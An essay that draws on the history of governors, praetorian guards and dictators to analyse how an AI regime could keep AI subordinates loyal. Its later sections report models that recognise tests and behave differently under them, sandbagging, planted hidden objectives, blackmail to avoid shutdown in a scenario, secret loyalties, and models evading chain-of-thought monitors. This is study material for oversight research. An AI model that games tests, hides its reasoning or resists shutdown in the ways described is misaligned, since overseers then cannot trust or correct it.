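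By then the caliph controlled little beyond central Iraq. The governor of Wasit, a city downriver from Baghdad, withheld taxes until the caliph gave him control of the army and finances in 936. Rival commanders fought over this position until 945, when Ahmad ibn Buya, one of three brothers who had conquered much of western Iran, entered Baghdad and took power. The Buyids deposed the reigning caliph within weeks but kept the office, and Abbasid caliphs remained in Baghdad until 1258.

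India's Mughal Empire broke up in a similar way after Aurangzeb's death in 1707. The governors of Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad were independent in practice by the 1720s, though they still acknowledged the emperor. In Bengal, as in Egypt, the empire had kept the posts of governor and revenue officer separate, but Murshid Quli Khan, the revenue officer, also became governor in 1717.

Few of these governors declared independence. The ruler's appointment gave them a lawful claim against local rivals, and they lost nothing by keeping his name on the coins. A province could stop obeying him long before it formally left the empire, so it is hard to date a breakup.

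### When loyalty pays

A simple condition shows what a ruler had to prevent. Suppose a revolt succeeds with probability p and wins a prize worth R, while failure brings a punishment that costs C. A self-interested governor stays loyal if the value of loyalty, V, is at least

pR − (1 − p)C.

Let R be 100 and C be 50. If p is 0.3, a revolt is worth −5, so even a governor with nothing to gain from loyalty will not rebel. If p rises to 0.5, a revolt is worth 25, and the ruler has to offer at least that much for loyalty. Revolt becomes the better choice above p = 1/3 when loyalty is worth nothing, and above p = 1/2 when loyalty is worth 25.

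Rulers often kept governors' sons at court as hostages, which raised C, the punishment for revolt. The table shows the value of a revolt if holding hostages doubles C.

| Chance of success | Value of revolt if C = 50 | Value of revolt if C = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −5 | −40 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 85 | 80 |

Hostages do much to deter a governor from a revolt that might fail, but little to deter him from one that will almost certainly succeed. An Lushan revolted while his son, who had married into the imperial family, was in Chang'an. The court then executed the son.

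Rotation lowers p, but it deprives the ruler of local knowledge and gives a governor who will soon leave a reason to take as much as he can from the province. Dividing the command also lowers p, because a rebel then needs the cooperation of someone who might report him, but it can lose wars. In 758 the Tang court sent nine governors against An Lushan's son without putting any one of them in charge, and the following spring their armies collapsed when they faced a smaller rebel force.

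The value of loyalty can also fall sharply without any change in the governor's strength. An's three commands were as strong in 752 as in 755, but by 755 his prospects at court had worsened. One governor's revolt can raise p for the rest, since the capital loses the province's taxes and the troops it sends to retake the province. That may be why breakaways often came in clusters.

### Paying governors to stay

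The economist Roger Myerson's *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy* (2015) examines how a ruler can most cheaply make loyalty worthwhile for governors. In his model, a governor can serve honestly, take bribes in secret or rebel. The ruler cannot see the bribes, only crises such as riots or raids, which happen under honest governors too but more often under corrupt ones.

In a lecture published by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Myerson worked through an example in which bribes are worth 1 a year to a governor and raise the rate of crises from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. To deter her from taking bribes, the ruler must reduce her future rewards by 1/(0.3 − 0.1), or 5, after each crisis. Rebelling is also worth 5 to her, after allowing for the chance of failure. The risk of rebellion is highest just after a crisis, when she knows that a penalty is coming. She must still have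 at least 5 in future rewards to lose after the penalty, so the ruler must owe her at least 10 at all times.

If a penalty reduces the credit a ruler owes a governor below 10, he cannot just dismiss her, because she would rebel first. Instead, he calls her to court for a trial with an uncertain result. For example, if a penalty after a crisis reduces her credit from 12 to 7, the trial gives her a 70% chance of returning to office with a credit of 10 and a 30% chance of leaving with nothing. The trial is worth 7 to her on average, which is better than rebelling.

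The ruler spends least by paying late, because a reward no longer motivates a governor once she has it. If governors trust him to honor a debt of up to 25, a new governor receives nothing until her credit has grown from 10 to 25, which takes about eleven years if there is no crisis. After that she receives 1.75 a year. If a crisis then occurs, she usually loses some years' pay but keeps her post. Dismissals fall to a few in ten thousand a year, from 5% a year when the ruler can owe no more than 10. Governors become an entrenched aristocracy, and the ruler owes them a great deal.

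A ruler with such debts is tempted to find his governors guilty, because dismissing one cancels his debt to that governor and lets him sell the vacant post. Governors therefore need witnesses, as in Myerson's example of the twelfth-century English Exchequer, where great officials watched the treasurer settle accounts with each sheriff. If governors do not trust the ruler to pay at least 10, no schedule of rewards will keep them both honest and loyal.

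The model fits An Lushan's fears better than Ibn Tulun's case, because Ibn Tulun arrived when the caliphs were too weak to promise or punish much. Myerson also simplifies the central problem by setting a fixed limit on how much governors trust the ruler, instead of deriving it from the ruler's own temptations. He has each governor decide alone, so the model leaves out revolts that spread.

### The price of weak governors

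After the Tang, Chinese emperors mostly tried to keep any official from becoming strong enough to rebel. By the Ming and Qing dynasties, they moved officials around the empire every three to five years and barred them from serving in their home counties (Ma and Rubin, 2018, *The Paradox of Power*). Usurpation became extremely rare, but the state became poor.

Sng attributes much of this poverty to the empire's size. Around 1,500 magistrates each governed a county, and only 56 censors (roving inspectors) watched the provinces, about one for every 27 counties. The court let magistrates add a surcharge for the cost of collecting taxes, but costs varied so much that it could not tell a fair surcharge from extortion. By one estimate Sng cites, magistrates illegally took about 45 million taels of silver a year in the early nineteenth century, while about 40 million in tax reached the treasury.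 Because peasants paid both, the emperor had to keep official taxes low to prevent revolts. The published version, Sng (2014), finds that the state taxed and administered especially lightly in regions far from Beijing.

Ma and Rubin think weak administration was partly a choice. An emperor who could seize anyone's property could not credibly promise his officials high salaries. But he could let them collect hidden income, and they could trust him not to take it because he could not find it. Better inspectors would have destroyed that trust. Ma and Rubin add that Myerson's remedy requires institutions that restrain the ruler, which an autocrat may refuse to build.

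The lower taxes far from Beijing support Sng's theory, but they do not explain why emperors did so little to improve their inspections. Ma and Rubin's theory does explain this. Sng and Moriguchi compared China with Japan, a much smaller country, and found that China taxed less per head. China's revenue also shrank after 1750 while its population grew. Both theories are consistent with these findings, since the two countries differed in more than size.

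A state that rotates its officials also has to rely on people who stay in the province. Myerson (2024) argues in *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* that a large state needs travelling officials who put the centre above local ties, but also rooted local families, because only people who expect to stay will invest in a district. The state has to win the trust of these families, who can judge local disputes that distant officials don't understand.

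The Qing system held until the large rebellions of the 1850s, when the court had to give provincial leaders the power to raise armies and money. The court never fully recovered that power. In 1911, within weeks of an army uprising in Wuchang, most provinces of China proper declared independence from the dynasty.

### Would an AI regime need governors?

The communication delay that led empires to rely on governors has almost disappeared on Earth, where a signal takes about 0.1 seconds to reach the far side of the planet by optical fibre. An AI regime could also run enough copies of a model to read every report from every county. Provided the copies were themselves trustworthy, this would ease a problem that Sng notes in dictatorships, where any new agency that watches the old ones needs watching too.

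Delay matters more to a mind that thinks faster. For a mind running a million times faster than a human, a one-way message delay of 0.1 seconds lasts about 28 subjective hours, so a question and its answer take more than two days. Mars is between 3 and 22 light-minutes from Earth. At a thousand times human speed, a one-way message to Mars takes about 2 to 15 subjective days, roughly as long as a letter took between Beijing and Shanghai under the Qing. At a million times human speed, it takes roughly 6 to 42 subjective years.

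Physical things are easier to control than these figures suggest. A tank or a construction robot doesn't move faster when the mind directing it thinks faster, and even an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers only 25 metres in a tenth of a second. A capital on Earth could learn of a physical revolt almost as soon as it began. It would have less chance of stopping a cyberattack or a secret agreement between AI systems, which could be complete before the first warning arrived. The regime could slow its provincial systems down, but then they would also defend it more slowly.

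If a human ruled, the delays that distance once caused would recur even inside the capital. An hour the ruler spent considering a report would be about 42 days for officials running a thousand times faster, and 114 years for those running a million times faster. They would have to settle nearly everything themselves, so even officials in the next room would have as much discretion as a Tang governor.

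On Mars, the greater problem would be sending force. News would arrive within minutes, but with present rockets reinforcements would take at least six months, and good launch opportunities come only about every 26 months. A Martian governor who controlled the local factories and weapons might have a high p even with good communications. The regime could transmit a loyal replacement at the speed of light, but the replacement could not take office unless whoever controlled the machines on Mars allowed it to run.

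### The same goals at a distance

Forethought answers that distant parts of a civilisation could all carry the same stable goals. If two parts developed different ways of pursuing those goals during a long separation, they could settle their differences when they met by using rules agreed and stored in advance.

An AI governor that cares only about the regime's goals gains nothing from owning a province, so the prize R in the loyalty condition is zero, and loyalty needs no reward even if a revolt would certainly succeed. No Tang emperor had a governor like that, so the history is a poor guide to whether the proposal would work. The governors would have to want the same outcome, however, since two governors who each wanted personal power would be rivals, as copies of Stalin might be.

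Governors with the same goals can still disagree about facts. Suppose a governor on Mars expects an order from Earth to destroy 40 units of something both sides value, and expects disobedience to start a conflict that would destroy 30. By the regime's own standards, disobeying would save 10 units. An agreed rule for settling disputes would prevent the disobedience if the governor thought that keeping the rule intact was worth more than 10 units, which it might well be over centuries of disputes. But if Earth and Mars held different records of what had happened, they could both apply the rule honestly and get different answers.

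Some decisions also cannot wait for a ruling. When Mars is farthest away, a question and its answer take 44 minutes, but a failing reactor may leave only ten minutes to act. The rule could let the governor act first and explain later, but human governors abused that discretion. Like the Qing court with surcharges, Earth could not easily tell whether an unusual decision was a sensible response to local conditions or a sign that the governor's goals had changed. Inspecting the governor's mind directly might help, if Earth could trust the inspection equipment on Mars.

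Forethought also warns that if separate parts of an institution each keep their own version of a complex goal, the versions may diverge and cause conflict. It therefore tentatively prefers that a central authority interpret such goals for everyone, as far as the speed of light allows. This is practical on Earth, where an AI regime could probably govern without a governor like An Lushan. But messages between stars take years, so each colony would have to interpret the goals for itself, and the regime would depend on having made those goals stable before the colonists left.

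The regime could reduce the risk of revolt on Mars by keeping the colony dependent on Earth. It might make the colony's weapons stop working unless a coded permission arrived from Earth every week, or manufacture essential computer chips only on Earth. Either measure would lower the chance of a successful revolt, as dividing a command once did. But if the link failed or Earth suffered a disaster, a loyal colony could be left defenceless or without spare parts, and surviving such a disaster is one of the main reasons to have a distant colony.

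## Guards and armies that turned on their rulers

Rotating governors and dividing their commands protected rulers from distant armies, but not from the soldiers around the palace. A ruler needs a force strong enough to defeat his enemies, and a force that strong can also replace him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Suppose a ruler might face 10,000 rebels and keeps 10,000 guards in the capital. If he keeps the guards together, nobody can stop them from seizing the palace. If he splits them into two rival corps of 5,000, each can stop the other, but neither can defeat the rebels alone.

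Many rulers hoped to escape the dilemma by recruiting outsiders, who had no relatives or allies among the ruler's rivals.

### Rome, Samarra and Istanbul

The Praetorian Guard, the strongest force in the city of Rome, mainly wanted money. Pertinax promised each guard 12,000 sesterces when he became emperor at the start of 193, but he also tried to restore discipline, and a few hundred of them killed him in March. The guards then took bids for the throne. Pertinax's father-in-law offered 20,000 sesterces a man, and a rich senator, Didius Julianus, won with 25,000, which was several years' pay. Julianus ruled for nine weeks, until Septimius Severus marched on Rome with the Danube legions.

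The guards of 193 were mostly Italians. Severus dismissed them all and replaced them with men from his own legions, who were strangers in Rome and owed him their promotion. The new guard had no such tie to later emperors, and it killed Elagabalus in 222 and the joint emperors Pupienus and Balbinus in 238.

The Abbasid caliph al-Mu'tasim, who ruled from 833 to 842, built an army of Turks, many of whom he had bought as slaves. They clashed with the people of Baghdad, so in 836 he moved the capital to Samarra. The move separated the troops from local factions but left later caliphs surrounded by Turkish soldiers. Within a generation their commanders had estates and offices to protect. Caliph al-Mutawakkil had one leading commander killed, recruited other troops to counter the Turks, and in 861 ordered the seizure of another commander's estates. Turkish officers murdered him that December, apparently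 with his eldest son's support. Over the next nine years the soldiers deposed or killed three more caliphs. One reportedly fell because he could not find 50,000 dinars to pay them. The killings stopped after 870, when a new caliph's brother took command of the troops, but by then the caliphs were losing control of Egypt and much of Iran.

The Ottoman sultans recruited their Janissary infantry by taking Christian boys from Balkan villages, converting them to Islam and forbidding them to marry. By 1622 many Janissaries had wives and trades, and some had enrolled their sons in the corps. Osman II blamed them for a failed campaign against Poland, and they believed he was about to raise a new army in Asia to replace them. They deposed him, and he was dead within days. In 1807 a revolt backed by the Janissaries overthrew Selim III, who had created a European-style army. Mahmud II spent years winning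 over senior officers and clerics and strengthening his artillery. When the Janissaries rebelled against a new drill in 1826, his gunners shelled their barracks, and he abolished the corps. That left him short of trained troops, and he lost a war with Russia in 1829 and another with his governor of Egypt by 1833.

Being outsiders kept these soldiers apart from the ruler's rivals but did not stop them from acting together or acquiring property and families. The political scientist Lisa Blaydes and the economist Eric Chaney note in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (2013) that slave soldiers had a place in society only through the ruler. This dependence made them very useful to him while they obeyed, but it also made their disobedience more disastrous. Egypt's slave soldiers, the Mamluks, killed their sultan in 1250 and took the throne.

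### Slave soldiers and barons

Blaydes and Chaney compared how long monarchs reigned in Western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns were about equally long in the eighth century, but Christian kings later came to rule longer than Muslim sultans.

Blaydes and Chaney attribute the difference to how rulers raised armies. In a passage that Blattman quotes on his blog, they write that European kings could not afford foreign mercenaries after Rome fell, so they relied on landed nobles, and these nobles could resist a king who abused his power. Sultans could buy soldiers abroad and had less need to bargain with local notables. A working-paper version of their study adds that European reigns began to lengthen around the time feudal institutions appeared.

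The timing fits, but primogeniture was also spreading in medieval Europe, and Kokkonen and Sundell found far fewer depositions under it. Broadstreet's *Feudalism as a Contested Concept* also warns that the label "feudal" is disputed. And a state can last a long time despite short reigns. The Mamluks ruled Egypt for 267 years, longer than Arbesman's average empire, although their forty-odd sultans averaged only about six years each.

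To protect their system, the Mamluks barred their sons from inheriting Mamluk status, which kept the army a body of outsiders. In separate work, Blaydes links this rule to individual Mamluks' plundering of state resources, which helped to undermine the system as farmland moved from state control into religious endowments and other partly private forms.

### How dictators lose power

Modern dictators also have most to fear from their own side. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik studied leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process, and he could establish what happened to 303 of them.

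| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls all 205 insider removals coups, but the insiders were not always soldiers. His examples include Leonid Brezhnev replacing Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Soldiers also decided some of the uprisings. In Romania in 1989, the army stopped using force against the crowds, and within three days Nicolae Ceaușescu was under arrest.

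In Svolik's account, a dictator's allies can restrain him only by threatening to replace him. If he takes power from them gradually, and they are never sure enough of success to rebel, he may become too strong for them to remove. Such rulers usually lose power in other ways. Stalin died of a stroke, and a foreign invasion ended Saddam Hussein's rule.

### Loyal or competent

A ruler can protect himself by choosing deputies who are too incompetent to overthrow him. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model this choice in *Dictators and Their Viziers*. In their model, a competent deputy is better at judging when the ruler is weak, and so when to betray him. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls it the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

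Suppose that, as in the governor's revolt described earlier, a deputy gains 100 if his coup succeeds and loses 50 if it fails. The coup succeeds only if the ruler is weak, which he is 30% of the time. A deputy who cannot tell when the ruler is weak would lose 5 on average by attempting a coup, so he stays loyal. A deputy who reads the signs correctly 80% of the time can wait until the ruler looks weak. There is then a 63% chance that the ruler is weak, and the deputy would gain about 45 on average by attempting a coup.

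If the ruler makes loyalty worth 25, he can safely employ a deputy who is correct up to 70% of the time. But he can deliver future rewards only if he survives, so his promises lose value when he looks weak, which is when he most needs them. Weak rulers therefore have the strongest reason to appoint mediocre deputies, who may then lose the rulers' wars.

### Replacing soldiers with machines

Forethought argues that AI systems could replace a regime's human supporters, partly because of their motives. Most humans will always have desires besides serving the regime, such as survival or status, but designers who understood AI well enough could make a system pursue its intended goal more single-mindedly. Such a system would not want a bonus, as the Praetorians did, or estates, as the Turkish commanders did. The ruler could also make it as competent as possible, since it would not use its judgement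 to time a betrayal.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that even dictators have needed many people to fight and administer for them, and those people could refuse. If AI systems replace those people, they argue, a small group could seize or keep power without wide support.

Automating the police and army would also remove a restraint on rulers. A government that recruits its police and soldiers from the population can't mistreat that population too badly, because the recruits may disobey orders or stand aside during a revolt. *Tearing at the Seams* (Von Knebel, 2026), a literature review, adds that governments often extended the vote when they needed large armies, and that military AI could make coups less likely and autocracy easier to maintain. The review treats military automation as a lesser threat to democracy than the automation of labour.

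As a rough estimate from Svolik's figures, a dictator's risk of forcible removal would fall by about two-thirds if no insider could ever remove him and nothing else changed. If machines also defeated every popular movement, only assassination and foreign intervention would remain, which account for 12% of forcible removals. These are risks to rulers, however, and many coups leave the state intact.

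Switching to an automated army would itself be dangerous. Osman II died because his soldiers thought he meant to replace them, and generals who expected to be replaced by machines would have the same reason to revolt while they still commanded troops.

### Who controls the machines

The claim holds only if the machines obey the ruler rather than whoever built, trained or maintains them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a developer could train secret loyalties into a system, so that it appears to serve its official master but serves someone else when it matters. Engineers who can send software updates to the army could also change whom it obeys later, without having planned this during training.

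Such a plot could be much easier to keep secret than a military one. Suppose each person the plotters approach has a 5% chance of reporting them. A coup that needs 50 officers then has an 8% chance of staying secret (0.95⁵⁰), while one that needs five engineers has a 77% chance.

The ruler could require several engineers to approve each update to the army's software. If five of nine must sign, five plotters can take over the army, and five can also block every repair. If seven must sign, a takeover needs seven plotters, but any three can block repairs and use that power to bargain with the ruler. He could keep the only signing key himself, but then anyone who stole it would command the army.

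The ruler would also need experts to tell him whether the software was safe, so he would again face the trade-off between loyalty and competence. A mediocre engineer may be unable to build a secret loyalty into a system, but he is also unlikely to find one that somebody else has built in. The ruler could dismiss all the engineers once the army worked and forbid further changes, but a regime with foreign rivals would soon have outdated weapons. An AI ruler might be able to check the software without human help, but it would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with its own software.

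If AI systems also did the building and maintenance, the ruler would depend on the systems themselves. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, because he can't easily use humans to control it at the same time. Misaligned systems might take power for themselves. Technical checks could reduce this risk, but the ruler would have to trust whoever ran them.

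When some human soldiers mutiny, others often stay loyal. Mahmud II survived the Janissaries' last revolt because his gunners did. If one model controlled every weapon, a fault in its goals could turn the whole army against the ruler at once. He could keep human troops as a safeguard, but they would protect him only if they could defeat the machines, and then they could also overthrow him.

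## Inspecting and resetting AI subordinates

A ruler with an automated army would have to be sure that the machines were loyal. An AI regime might be able to read its subordinates' minds and return them to the state they were in when it appointed them. Human rulers could do neither with their governors, and relied on inspectors, hostages and rotation to control them.

### Hidden action and hidden type

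In the earlier example of the king and his tax collector, the king can't see what the collector does with the grain, a problem economists call hidden action. He also can't see whether the collector would steal if the collector were sure of getting away with it. This second problem is called hidden type, where "type" here means what a delegate wants. An inspector who counts every cart may stop the theft, but he learns little about what the collector would do if the king lost a war, because a disloyal collector who expects an inspection behaves like an honest one.

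Copies of an AI model all start work with the same character, so a regime that appoints 1,000 of them has to judge only one model, while a king has to judge each of his 1,000 officers. But if the regime wrongly judges the model to be loyal, all 1,000 copies will be disloyal.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* proposes five tools for keeping AI subordinates loyal. The table shows what each could do about the two problems.

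| Tool | Hidden action | Hidden type |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tests | Show only what a system does in the test | Show how it responds to temptation, if it believes the situation is real |
| Reading internal computations | Can reveal the purpose of an act as it happens | Can reveal lasting goals |
| Supervision by copies that know less | Can block a dangerous act | Does little if supervisor and worker share a flaw |
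| Resets | Cut long-running plans short | Undo changes since the tested state, but not a flaw that was already there |
| Majority votes | Stop one system from acting alone | Outvote a few disloyal systems, but not a disloyal majority |

### Simulated temptations

A regime can put an AI system in a simulated crisis and watch what it does. For example, testers might send it a forged letter in which a general reveals plans for a coup, and see whether it reports him. A human officer who has been tested this way once will suspect every later letter, but testers can reset a model and repeat the test thousands of times.

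Even a perfect record leaves some risk. If a system passes 3,000 such tests, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If a regime had a million copies and each faced one real temptation a year, it might still suffer up to 1,000 betrayals a year. This limit holds only if the system behaves the same way in service as in tests.

Forethought answers that testers as capable as the system would notice any flaw that could reveal it was being tested, and could remove that flaw. This works as long as the regime never improves its AI. If the regime builds a stronger model, Forethought suggests having many fast copies of a slightly weaker model check each of the stronger model's decisions.

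Some situations also last too long or cost too much to simulate. Forethought proposes supervising AI systems whenever they encounter these situations. The fall of the capital is probably one of them, but it is also when a system is most likely to lose contact with its supervisors.

### Blind audits

To measure how well auditors can find a hidden type, Marks and colleagues planted a secret objective in a language model (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The model had learned that the programs that score answers during training had certain biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. It catered to those biases and concealed this from users. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective without being told what it was. The result is encouraging, but three successes in four attempts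 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger trial with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, as the auditor. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit it. They told the auditor that each model had a planted behaviour and let it submit ten guesses, any one of which could count as a success if correct.

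The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read internal computations did less well. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% for the group of models hardest to audit.

The auditor's success also varied widely between behaviours. In conversation, it detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of agreeing with users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. Repeated audits of the same model would therefore help a regime less than it might expect, because they would tend to miss the same things. A stronger auditor would probably do better, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident in training.

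An audit can also condemn loyal systems. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute and two partners in which auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests (sandbagging). After 160 hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They had missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models. In a second phase, when they could also train the models, they classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had declared every model honest.

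This was a severe test, since an opposing team had built the models to mislead the auditors, and one game with five models cannot establish an error rate. The auditors also found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from a test made it perform at its full ability on that test. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so the auditors could not use it to identify which models were sandbagging, but a regime could apply it to every system without knowing. It would still need to know which tasks to train them on, and restoring their performance would not necessarily make them loyal.

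### Models that recognise a test

A loyalty test is much less informative if the subject knows it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models using 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of three American companies did better than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

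Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test, but not whether they act on it. The evidence on that conflicts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

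Other experiments have found large effects. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. An inspector who saw only the attempts with that line would have underestimated the rate almost fivefold. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. These results come from a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

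Models can also behave worse in a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that examined whether six models respected warnings. The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable real tasks. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match tests with real tasks only approximately.

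Knowing that a model has recognised a test is therefore not enough to correct the result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that recognising a test influenced a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema objects that the company did not say how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

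Telling a system that someone is watching can likewise hide what it would do unseen. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes an experiment in which ten models, mostly older or smaller ones, could either follow a rule or express a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by an average of 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. If a regime convinced all its systems that they were always under observation, that belief would control their actions only while it lasted, and it would make their type harder to discover.

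### Reading internal computations

If a regime could read a system's goals directly, the system's ability to recognise a test would matter less. Forethought suggests that supervisors might even alter a system's beliefs to see what it would do if it were sure nobody was testing it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) came close to doing this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, examines the numbers inside a model as it processes a text. It estimates how much those numbers raise the chance that the model will produce each word, now or later, averaged over a thousand sample texts. This gives a short list of words that the model is disposed to use but has not written.

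The researchers applied the lens to a fictional scenario in which the model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, words such as "leverage" and "survival" appeared in the readout, but so did "fake" and "fictional". Without interference, the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to words like "fake", it identified the situation as a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%.

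The model still did not attempt blackmail in the other 167 runs, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour. The 7% is also not a reliable estimate of how often it would attempt blackmail in a real office, because suppressing those signals may have affected its judgement in other ways. But the experiment found a tendency that observing the model's behaviour alone had not revealed.

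Gurnee and colleagues also examined the model that Marks and colleagues had given a secret objective. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readout even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23, and never appeared in a comparable model without the objective. This is strong evidence that planted goals can leave a visible trace. However, the researchers knew the objective and could choose which words to count, whereas a ruler looking for unknown disloyalty would not know which words to look for.

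In another case, a model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and later safety training had improved its behaviour in conversation but not in programming. When it received ordinary requests for code, words like "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the readout, but the lens detected nothing on other subjects. An inspector who looked only at those subjects would have passed the model. Gurnee and colleagues add that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might not appear in the readout.

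### Reading written reasoning

Developers also check what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, stated that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it could underperform on tests unnoticed and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the monitors.

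OpenAI said its findings came largely from adversarial tests like these. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card as saying that the standard tests also showed a decline, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's description of the decrease as "substantial". Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says OpenAI reported in November that the next version of Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated.

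OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra's behaviour raised about half as many serious warnings. A subordinate can therefore become more loyal and harder to check at the same time. But the evidence for the greater loyalty comes partly from tests and monitors, which are less informative about a model that recognises tests and reveals less of its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

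### Less-exposed supervisors and resets

Forethought accepts that a system's goals may change as it learns, so it would give the most authority to systems that had learned the least since their last test. If an AI engineer spent a year designing a new weapon, copies of the engineer that had spent only a few hours on the subject would have to approve each design. Supervisors who know less about the work are less likely to have had their goals changed by it, but they could more easily miss a dangerous feature. They could also monitor selected parts of the engineer's computations for signs that its goals had changed, without reading the arguments that caused the change.

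Resetting AI subordinates keeps disloyalty from building up, but it erases the experience that made them useful. Emperors who rotated their governors faced a similar tradeoff. Suppose each AI copy takes six months to learn its job and has a 1% chance of becoming disloyal each year. If the regime resets every copy annually, about 0.5% are disloyal at any time, but each copy spends half its time learning. If it resets them every ten years, each copy spends only 5% of its time learning, but about 5% are disloyal at any time.

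The regime could reduce the loss by training one copy for a job, testing it thoroughly, and resetting the others to that state. Forethought proposes finding the smallest change to a trusted system that gives it a new skill. This would preserve general training, but not knowledge of last month's negotiations or a smuggling route discovered yesterday. A copy could leave notes for its replacement, but the notes might pass on whatever had changed its goals.

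A reset also cannot repair a flaw that was present in the tested state, so if the original model was disloyal, every reset produces another disloyal copy. If the regime resets a suspect model without first saving a copy to study, it destroys the evidence of what went wrong.

### A vote among judges

Forethought suggests that a regime could cancel out random changes in individual AI systems by having many of them, with slightly different backgrounds, judge a question separately and taking the majority verdict. If five systems judge whether a subordinate is loyal, and each is independently wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 cases.

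Copies of one model are unlikely to err independently, because a fault from a shared source can affect many of them at once. This is called a common-cause failure. If five judges each err in 1% of cases, and half of each judge's errors come from such a fault, all five are wrong together in 0.5% of cases. Adding more copies as judges can't reduce the error rate below that level.

| Number of judges | Errors independent | A tenth of each judge's error shared | Half of each judge's error shared |
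|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10% | 0.50% |

If the regime's survival depended on one such verdict a year, five independent judges would make a fatal mistake about once every 100,000 years. Judges that shared half their error would make one about every 200 years, close to the average lifespan of the empires Arbesman studied. Even judges that shared only a hundredth of their error would make one at least every 10,000 years, ten times as often as independent judges.

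Developers already rely on inspectors that may share errors. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that most of the systems used to evaluate this Anthropic model came from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

Judges from different companies may also share errors. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, six models from three companies judged whether records of real use came from tests. All six found the records produced by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. The researchers attribute this mainly to the models' writing style. The experiment shows that an irrelevant feature can bias models from different companies in the same direction, though it did not concern loyalty. The regime would have to measure how often its judges made the same mistakes, using cases where it already knew the right answer.

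### Inspecting the inspectors

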